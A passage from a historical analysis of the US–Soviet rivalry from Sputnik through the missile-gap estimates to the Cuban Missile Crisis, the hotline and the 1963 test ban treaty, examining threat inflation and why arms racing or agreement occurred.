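Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, seems to have valued the launch more once he saw how foreigners reacted. By his own account, on the night of the launch he congratulated the engineers and "calmly went to bed". By 9 October he was telling the *New York Times* that only "technically ignorant people" could still doubt that he had an intercontinental missile. The next day Dulles told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had "moved all his propaganda guns into place", mainly to impress poorer countries. Soviet engineers then hastily built Sputnik 2 from a spare satellite design and a capsule meant for short rocket flights, and launched it just in time for the fortieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

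The evidence that Khrushchev changed his mind is only indirect. *Pravda*'s announcement of 5 October, which Nebraska Studies reproduces, already connected space flight with the labour of "the new socialist society". Quarles told the council that being first had been a prime objective of the Soviet programme from the start. Khrushchev may have wanted prestige all along and been surprised only by how much he got.

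Khrushchev gained prestige by appearing to have working missiles, but his boasts also gave the United States a reason to build more of its own. Soviet secrecy left Americans with few facts to check those boasts against, and American Heritage argues that many responded to this lack of information with fear.

### Did politicians make the race?

The Space Review holds Lyndon Johnson "primarily responsible" for starting the space race and says that Eisenhower and Khrushchev both expected the excitement to fade. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues more broadly that most Americans did not panic and that "elite voices" in politics and the press created the crisis, with help from defence companies and scientists who hoped for money.

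The polls and Reedy's memo both support this view. But others had reacted before Reedy wrote to Johnson. Symington demanded an investigation almost immediately, although he too had an election in mind. Eisenhower asked for the army rocket on 8 October. Two days later Arthur Larson, one of his officials, asked the National Security Council whether the United States had plans to be first to reach the moon or put a person in orbit. Larson had no obvious votes to gain by asking this in a secret meeting. He worried that repeated defeats would do the country tremendous damage.

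Foreign opinion gave officials another reason to act. The U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), dated the same day as Reedy's memo, reported that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies feared a shift in the military balance. It added that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more anxious. The effect lasted, and the agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (July 1959) found "a revolutionary revision of estimates of Soviet power". The agency's job was to promote the country's image abroad, which may have inclined it to take prestige seriously.

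Some of what the United States did after Sputnik was not a response to it. *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) argues that historians have wrongly judged Eisenhower's space policy solely as a reaction to the launch. The air force had signed its first production contract for a spy satellite in October 1956, and annual spending on missiles had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

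The claim that politicians created the space race is therefore about half right. Sputnik alone would probably have led to an Army launch and some extra money for rockets. But without Johnson and the press, Eisenhower might well have kept space work inside the Pentagon and spent less.

### Scoring the case

Sputnik is a case of racing. In the two years after the launch, the American and Soviet governments did not agree on any communication channel, joint statement or limit for satellites or rockets. The launch was a capability shock, and both the US Army's rocket engineers and Lyndon Johnson benefited at home from raising alarm about it.

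The intelligence was ambiguous to Congress and the public but much less so to President Eisenhower, who had seen the U-2 photographs. He wanted to do less than most people who had not seen them, which fits the idea that ambiguity pushes governments towards racing. But he also believed in balanced budgets and would probably have resisted new spending anyway.

No worked-out plan for limiting rockets or sharing space was ready in October 1957, so the fourth feature was present too. Because all four were present, it is impossible to tell from Sputnik which mattered most. There is also some reason to doubt that a plan would have helped. Within a week of the launch, the Soviet Union offered to carry American instruments on one of its satellites. Quarles told the National Security Council that the administration was inclined "to find a good reason to refuse", because American instruments were better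 and the Soviets would learn more from the exchange. Eisenhower was wary of any bilateral talks that his allies might see as an attempt to dictate to the world, and he did not make his own offer on the peaceful use of space until 1958. Time described commentators who suggested a negotiated peace as "hysterical".

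## The missile gap, 1957–1961, and the political rewards of threat inflation

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) or soon would be. The rocket that launched Sputnik also raised a more specific fear, that a few hundred Soviet missiles might destroy most American bombers on the ground. The United States relied on those bombers to deter a nuclear attack. But in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only about four ICBMs ready to fire. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in service than the United States did during those years.

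### The estimates

In the spring of 1957 Eisenhower's government set up the Security Resources Panel to study how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The panel's *Report to the President* (1957) is usually called the Gaither Report, after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither. It was delivered on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik 2, and went well beyond civil defence. The panel found nothing in Soviet policy since 1945 to refute the view that Moscow was expansionist, which is the premise of the deterrence model. It warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when Soviet missiles might catch American bombers almost defenceless.

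The panel wanted to raise the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, spread the bombers over more bases and build fallout shelters across the country. The programme would have cost $44 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. The panel also complained that the government had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do.

The main official forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA director issued on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints two detailed accounts of these forecasts, one by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter and one by the journalist Fred Kaplan. The figures for June 1961 also appear in the original estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

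| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither Report, November 1957 | Enough to threaten most US bombers, from 1959 | – | – | – |
| Joint estimate, November 1957 | – | 500 by the end of 1961, in a crash programme | 500 by the end of 1962, otherwise | – |
| Joint estimate, August 1958 | 100 during 1960 | 500 during 1961 or 1962 | – | – |
| Joint estimate, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
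| Air force, February 1960 | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| CIA, August 1960 | – | Between 50 and 200 | – | 400 |
| Air force, August 1960 | 35 | 200 | – | 700 |
| Army and navy, August 1960 | A few | 50 | – | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Air force, June 1961 | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Army and navy, June 1961 | – | A few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | – | 10–25 in September | – | – |
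| **Later CIA count** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The figures from 1957 and 1958 are for missiles, while most of the later ones are for launchers, which matter more because a missile can't be fired without one. Sources differ slightly on the true number. The Arms Control Association says the first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960 and only two were in place by the end of that year, while the CIA's figure for mid-1960 is four. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, American analysts put the number of working launchers at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963.

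None of these differences affects the main result. The joint forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and still about four to five times too high for mid-1963.

### How the analysts went wrong

The figure of 500 came from an earlier scare about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They then made guesses about the factory's floor space, a second shift of workers and a second plant that the Soviets had yet to build, and estimated that there would be roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The estimate seemed right to them because they also believed that the Soviets needed about 500 to attack the United States.

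CIA economists noticed from tail numbers that the Soviet factory was making Bison bombers in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed. The bomber forecast collapsed in 1957, just as the Soviets tested their first ICBM. According to Kaplan, air force analysts essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in their forecast and kept the figure of 500.

With missiles too, analysts started from how many Soviet factories could make, and politicians and newspapers treated the result as a forecast of actual production. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had described "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new estimate was the first to give a probable outcome. The change looked suspicious because it lowered the numbers in an election year. A week later Lyndon Johnson opened a Senate hearing, partly to find out why the "yardstick" had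 changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, replied that his analysts now had more evidence about Soviet decisions.

Analysts' best evidence came from missile tests, which supported both high and low estimates of Soviet deployment. The Soviets kept testing the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely. Soviet leaders had actually decided to deploy very few of these cumbersome rockets and wait for smaller missiles. But there were too few tests for a crash programme. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959 and found 25. The panel concluded that the Soviets were moving at a "deliberate" pace, yet still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

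Photographs could not settle the matter, because the U-2s covered the test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints. Flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down the pilot Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected missile base in the north. Air force officers could always say that the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, gave briefings on the barn silos and monasteries that might be hiding them.

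Photographs showing no missiles should have counted for more than they did. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. The NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst who worked on the follow-up study, reports that the group could confirm only one, the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. One empty site is weak evidence, but by Bayes' rule dozens should have lowered the missile estimates considerably.

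Nikita Khrushchev made the analysts' work harder by bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the "mass production" of ICBMs, and that June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. He told his son that the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. In the JFK Library's 2011 panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali says Soviet records show that the country's leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the means to strike first. Late in 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend more on consumers, cut his conventional forces and cover the weakness with boasts. Naftali points out that Khrushchev did not foresee that this would backfire. The resulting spiral was unusual because the frightened state was exaggerating its strength.

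The ambiguity of the intelligence did not make the American error inevitable. British analysts had much the same intelligence but forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, apparently because they started from different assumptions. They were not simply better forecasters, since they did relatively badly on shorter-range missiles.

### Who gained from the high numbers

The air force gained most directly from high estimates of the Soviet missile force, which would justify more American bombers and missiles, and with them a larger share of the defence budget. The army and navy, which wanted the same money for other things, produced the lowest forecasts. These proved the closest to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the air force took them seriously at the time, partly because the motive was so obvious. The CIA also had a stake, because challenging the air force's figures was a way into military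 analysis, which had belonged to the armed services.

Contractors also had reason to want high estimates of Soviet missile strength. Thomas Lanphier was assistant to the president of Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. He had earlier worked for Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the air force. In the summer of 1958 Lanphier told Symington that CIA officials were hiding Soviet missile tests from their own director, Allen Dulles, and the two men took the complaint to Dulles. An air force colonel investigated and confirmed the CIA's count of six tests. Lanphier's sources may have also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Symington still took the charge to Eisenhower.

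Naftali says that air force officials leaked their own estimates to Joseph Alsop and other columnists, who printed the wildest of them. Few readers could check these figures. In October 1959 Alsop wrote that the Soviets might have 1,500 missiles by 1963, compared with 130 American ones. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article of the period, reported that many officials in Washington thought Khrushchev was putting pressure on Berlin because he believed he now had military superiority.

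The missile gap gave the Democrats an issue for two elections, much as Johnson's aide had hoped after Sputnik. John F. Kennedy, running for re-election to the Senate in 1958, blamed the supposed Soviet lead on "complacent miscalculations" and budget cuts. Eisenhower was still keeping the U-2 flights secret, and secrecy was also why Vice President Nixon refused to rebut the charge in the 1960 campaign, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*.

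Many of the people who repeated the high figures probably believed them. Symington and his colleagues had mostly heard the air force's version. So had the analysts at RAND, a think tank that worked for the air force, because the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors after 1958. RAND's analysts did not know that other agencies were forecasting 50 Soviet missiles, so they thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150.

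### What Kennedy knew

On 23 July 1960 Dulles briefed Kennedy, by then the Democratic presidential candidate, for just over two hours. Day's account in *Of myths and missiles* relies on Dulles's letter reporting the meeting to Eisenhower. The briefing covered Soviet missiles, but when Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles told him that this was a question for the Defense Department. Johnson had the same briefing five days later. In October Kennedy still said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

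Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was uninformed until he took office, but does not call him a liar, since nobody could yet rule out a large Soviet force. The joint estimate in force that July projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and in 1957 the United States had planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by then. Those figures support Day's caution, since they pointed to a future gap even though none existed yet. The NSA memoir similarly describes Kennedy as "merely reflecting" the estimates of the time. But he could have used the army's and navy's figures, and a study that the Arms Control Association cites concludes that he chose to believe the air force instead.

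Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who had helped lead the Gaither panel, told Kennedy during the transition that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy later joked on a White House tape that he was one of those who had spread the myth. He also suggested that Eisenhower's officials had helped create it, and in 1963 he asked for a study of how it had come about. The request suggests that he had not knowingly invented the gap, though he may have hoped to share the blame. He probably thought a gap was plausible, found it useful and did not look hard for reasons to doubt it.

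### How the gap closed, and why the missiles came anyway

The first fully successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were not very sharp, and photographing enough of the country took another year. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. The June estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100, and the CIA explained that the figure rested largely on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and a judgement about what the analysts had probably missed.

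Photographs from June and July 1961 showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the air force dissented again, and four days later Alsop published the main findings. Even the new figure was several times too high. The administration then had the deputy defence secretary announce in a speech that the United States was ahead. Naftali believes that this public humiliation helped push Khrushchev into the risks he took in 1962.

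The historian Christopher Preble notes that two extra spending bills raised the defence budget by more than 15 per cent within months of Kennedy's inauguration, and argues that his government kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify the build-up. But Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no sign of a gap, which fits this argument poorly. Whatever the government's motive, the increase paid for some programmes that lasted for decades.

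The largest was Minuteman, a new ICBM that burned solid fuel and so could launch within minutes. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 of them, according to Gresham, a popular historian. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, reports that the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned force, which officials had based on an exaggerated estimate, was too large and whether it might provoke a Soviet build-up. But at a meeting in November, officials settled on 1,200 ICBMs. The United States eventually built about 1,000 Minutemen.

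Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many missiles. According to Naftali, the answer was political, since the United States might be behind in four years if the Soviets started a large programme the next day. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, and by late 1963 they had more than a hundred launchers. That was far fewer than the joint estimates of 1960 had forecast, and it did not require an American force of 1,000.

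The missile gap counts as racing. It also meets the lowest level of negotiation, because American and Soviet experts met in Geneva in late 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks, though they agreed on nothing. The case fits the idea that states race when politicians gain at home from raising alarm. It gives less support to the idea that ambiguous intelligence causes racing. Eisenhower, who had seen the bomber gap vanish, resisted a crash programme while the evidence was still unclear, and Kennedy's officials approved a large force two months after it became clear. By then the only uncertainty left was the size of the future Soviet force, which is always uncertain.

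### The theory of threat inflation

Political scientists have tried to explain how threat inflation succeeds. In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer treat it as an effort by elites to raise more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify.

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) gives an economic explanation. The groups that profit from arms or expansion are small and well organised, and each stands to gain a lot, while the cost is spread across everyone else. These groups support one another's programmes and promote "myths" that make the combined programmes look necessary for security. Some come to believe their own propaganda. Snyder expects democracies to correct such errors better than most states because the people who pay can vote.

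The alliance of air force officers, a missile company and ambitious senators fits Snyder's account well, but the way the alarm was corrected does not. Voters rewarded the alarm in 1960, or at least did not punish it, and intelligence analysts ended it with satellite photographs. Rivalry between the services also helped, since the army and navy had their own reasons to argue for low estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

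Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, asks why open debate in the United States failed to expose weak claims about Iraq before the 2003 war. He puts much of the blame on the president's control over secret intelligence. In the missile gap debate, the exaggeration came instead from the president's critics, who had less information than he did. But secrecy again protected the false claim, because Eisenhower would not publish the evidence against it.

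Kaufmann also gives signs that distinguish threat inflation from honest error, including circular reasoning, double standards for evidence, and worst-case claims on several unrelated questions at once. The air force's case had at least two of these. Its analysts derived the figure of 500 from an assumed Soviet plan to attack and then treated the figure as evidence of the plan, and some officers took the absence of visible missiles as a sign of concealment. The CIA's forecasts show these faults less clearly but were also far too high, so a large error does not by itself prove threat inflation.

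The main objection to the theory is that a high estimate can be prudent. Kennedy said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country to "err on the side of security". Richard Perle made a case for arming when in doubt, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that failing to prepare for a large Soviet force that exists is 20 times as bad as preparing for one that does not. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a large force is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

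If an unnecessary build-up also sets off a race that costs another 4, as can happen in the spiral model, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Prudence is also a reason to buy a margin of safety, but not to misreport the odds. Analysts can give their best forecast, state its uncertainty separately, and let the president decide how large a margin to buy. Some safety measures are also less provocative than others. Besides 600 ICBMs, the Gaither panel recommended early-warning radar and spreading bombers across more bases. The radar and the extra bases would have made a surprise attack less tempting whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred.

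## The Cuban Missile Crisis and the agreements of 1963

By late 1961 American satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union could fire at the United States from its own territory. The following summer Khrushchev began secretly shipping shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they would be close enough to reach much of the United States. He told Kennedy that he only wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but the missiles would also have offset part of the American lead.

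According to the U.S. Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, after a spy plane photographed the launch sites in October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, all wanted to bomb the sites and then invade Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Within ten months the two governments agreed on an emergency communications link and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

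### Near misses and slow messages

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events during the crisis. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an online timeline from JFK: The Last Speech, American bombers carrying nuclear weapons repeatedly flew towards the Soviet border and then turned away, and Khrushchev heard about these flights only a day or two later. The JFK Library records that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, privately urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded.

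The two leaders also had no quick way to reach each other. On 26 October a messenger delivered a letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. Embassy staff had to translate it and send it by telegram, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, it took more than eleven hours to reach Washington. Two days later Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had arrived (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

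Khrushchev used most of the delayed letter to defend the Soviet weapons in Cuba, protest against the blockade and offer to stop shipping arms if the United States promised not to invade. But he also warned about losing control, comparing the crisis to a rope with a knot in it (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). The harder he and Kennedy pulled on the ends, the tighter the knot would become, until neither could untie it. If war came, he wrote, "it would not be in our power to stop it".

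After the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev kept writing about the danger and connected it to nuclear testing. In his reply of 28 October, quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy suggested that "as we step back from danger" they should give priority to a test ban and to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev wrote on 19 December that with the crisis over they could solve "a far simpler question", ending tests. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that perhaps only people responsible for such weapons fully understood the devastation they would cause. Khrushchev and Brezhnev's (1962) New Year greeting, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, credited a compromise with averting the "fatal development" of that year's events.

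Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October 1962 is better evidence that he feared war than a speech given after the 1963 treaty would be, because he wrote it in private and before any agreement existed. He still had a reason to stress what the two leaders had in common, since he wanted Kennedy to call off his ships.

### The quarrel over inspections

American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and their governments had stopped testing for almost three years until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The main obstacle was underground tests, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Khrushchev regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

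The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had claimed their country had at most 60 such tremors a year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Dean's upper limit was 20 inspections.

On the day after the American elections in November 1962, Dean discussed the number of inspections with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. By Dean's account, he said better instruments might allow the United States to accept something closer to eight or ten. But Khrushchev came to believe Dean had mentioned two to four. In his letter of 19 December he accepted the principle of inspections and offered two or three a year, apparently thinking this would settle the matter. Kennedy replied that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding".

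Kuznetsov later told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean had been willing to accept three inspections. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied this completely. He recalled that Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev demanding no more than two or three, and that when Dean refused, Kuznetsov answered "then there can be no agreement". Dean had good reason to deny making an unauthorised offer, but it would have been strange for him to drop suddenly from at least 12 inspections to three. His letter also contains a possible explanation for the conflicting accounts. Dean said what he meant by a "small" number of inspections only after Kuznetsov reminded him of an earlier remark that used the word.

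Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that he still considered inspections unnecessary and had offered them only for the sake of agreement. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes another reason from his memoirs, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The secrecy that had helped him bluff about missiles now made a treaty harder to get.

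By April 1963 the United States and Britain had reduced their demand to seven inspections, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In a joint letter printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve".

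Seven inspections a year would have discouraged a series of secret tests much better than three, but neither number would have offered much protection against an isolated test. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 60 unidentified tremors in a year, that ten of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one test, seven a 74 per cent chance and twelve a 91 per cent chance. If only one tremor were a test, the chances would be 5, 12 and 20 per cent. Real inspectors would have done somewhat better, because they could have used other intelligence to choose the sites.

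Besides the number of inspections, the two sides had not settled how large an area the inspectors could search or who would be on the teams. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number first, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle these details first. Their letter mentioned the idea of a single quota to cover several years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, though the letter contained no such figure. The article also reported that Khrushchev had hinted at withdrawing even his offer of two or three.

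### The hotline

The hotline was easier to negotiate. Both governments had suggested something like it before the crisis. The United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal in its own draft in July. But the Soviet Union would accept a link only as part of its whole disarmament plan, which had little chance of success.

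On 12 December 1962 American diplomats circulated a paper in Geneva proposing several measures against accidental war, and said governments could adopt any of them separately. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) on 20 June, eight months after the crisis. The crisis did not give them the idea, but it probably helps explain why the Soviet Union no longer insisted on the rest of its plan.

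The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not a telephone. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, so messages still had to be translated, but the hotline removed most of the other causes of the delay on 26 October. Each government also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States used the line during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about the movements of its fleet. The line was used again during the war of 1973.

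### From Kennedy's speech to the treaty

In their April letter Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to send senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev eventually accepted. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He also promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained, according to the introduction to the Miller Center's transcript of the speech (Kennedy 1963, *American University Commencement*). Khrushchev called the address the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt".

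Kennedy had said the talks would aim at a comprehensive ban, but on 2 July Khrushchev called for a treaty covering only the atmosphere, outer space and the seas. He had rejected a similar proposal from the United States and Britain the year before. The talks began on 15 July, and the negotiators wrote the treaty in only ten days, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The foreign ministers of the three countries signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

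Leaving underground tests out of the treaty ended the quarrel over inspections because other kinds of test are much easier to detect from abroad. Wind carries radioactive debris from an explosion in the air across borders, where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion can keep nearly all its debris in the rock, leaving foreign governments little evidence except the tremor. The Joint Chiefs advised in the U.S. Department of State's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) that under the limited treaty the requirement for on-site verification was "no longer applicable".

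The chiefs still thought the Soviet Union might get away with an occasional test about the size of the Nagasaki bomb high above the remote southern hemisphere, or a very large one in outer space. Even if American experts were sure of a violation, they might not be able to prove it to other countries. The United States therefore accepted some risk of undetected tests. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the risk without a treaty was greater.

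The treaty also prohibits peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments, since nobody could easily tell them from weapons tests. It bans underground explosions that spread debris beyond a country's borders as well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ended their atmospheric tests, which benefited public health. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study that tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. But France and China did not sign the treaty. France went on to hold 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964, held 22 more by 1980.

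### What both sides went on building

The superpowers kept developing new weapons after the treaty. They moved their tests underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made arms development easier by turning such tests into a routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official told Congress that without the tests held since 1963, two new American missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets.

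Continued testing was part of the price of the treaty at home. In their memorandum of 16 July the Joint Chiefs had judged a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous". Two-thirds of the Senate had to consent to the treaty, and the chiefs' opposition could have defeated it. In August they agreed to support it on four conditions, known as the Safeguards, which Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, sets out:

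- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

On 10 September Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that he would meet these conditions. Medalia considers the assurances important in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate. The vote on 24 September was 80 to 19, so fifteen senators would have had to change sides to defeat the treaty. The chiefs might not have been able to sway that many on their own, but together with Dirksen they probably could have.

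Within weeks, officials asked Congress to fund the Safeguards. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) records a request to increase the operating budget for nuclear weapons by $94.6 million, or about 14 per cent, to $783 million. Officials also asked for $17.9 million to build twelve new facilities, including a $255,000 extension to a cafeteria at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The treaty probably did not create the need for the extension, and the laboratories may have used the Safeguards to pay for things they already wanted. Craig Hosmer, a congressman on the committee, thought the true cost would be about $1 billion in capital spending and another $250 million a year. The Joint Chiefs were still reporting in 1977 on whether the government was keeping its promises, according to a record released by the U.S. Department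 of Defense.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63, October 18* (1963) forecast that the Soviet force would grow from just over 100 working launchers for intercontinental missiles to between 250 and 350 by mid-1965, and to between 400 and 700 by mid-1969. American analysts did not expect a crash programme. After several years of forecasting far too many Soviet missiles, they now forecast too few, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

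This build-up began before the Cuban crisis, so its early part was not a response to humiliation there. Before December 1961, Soviet crews had begun work on all 18 of the launch complexes that the analysts had found. Work then paused in the summer and autumn of 1962, which the analysts attributed mainly to technical problems. The crisis may well have influenced the much larger programme that came later, but the Soviet Union was far behind and had reason to build more missiles anyway.

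### Did fear cause the treaty?

Fear of war explains the hotline better than it explains the test ban. The crisis had shown how slowly the two leaders communicated, and a teleprinter link directly addressed that. The test ban mostly dealt with fallout, which had worried people since the 1950s, and with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Such a ban would not have made the crisis less dangerous.

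Medalia says that the crisis led Kennedy to push harder for a test ban, and judging by the letters, it seems to have made Khrushchev more willing too. If fear had been enough, they should have agreed in the winter, when the memory was freshest, but they spent it arguing about inspections. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, so something besides fear must explain why he changed his mind then.

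Khrushchev may have agreed to the test ban because of his quarrel with China. Chinese and Soviet leaders were holding bitter talks in Moscow at roughly the same time as the test ban negotiations, and the Chinese regarded the treaty as aimed at them. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on a highly emotional subject. The timing fits this explanation well, but the explanation rests largely on what an American thought Khrushchev wanted. When Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, Khrushchev was not interested and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb. He may have wanted to embarrass China without caring much whether the treaty stopped its tests.

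Kennedy was also concerned about China. He feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and his advisers hoped a treaty would put pressure on Beijing. These concerns help explain why he wanted an agreement so much, but he had them before the crisis.

Better verification is a weaker explanation for the timing. The United States first suggested a limited ban in 1959, so its officials already thought they could detect most tests above ground. Satellites contributed little, because the photographic ones could count missile sites but were not designed to detect explosions. The first American satellites built for that purpose went up in October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force. Verification does explain the treaty's scope, since the two sides agreed to ban only the tests they could check without inspectors.

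The military balance may have helped reassure Kennedy. By 1963 American officials knew that they had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union. The two countries had also tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so they probably had less to lose by stopping atmospheric tests. But the United States had known it was ahead since late 1961, and the Joint Chiefs still worried that the Soviet Union led in very large bombs. An American lead also does little to explain why Khrushchev, who was behind, accepted the treaty.

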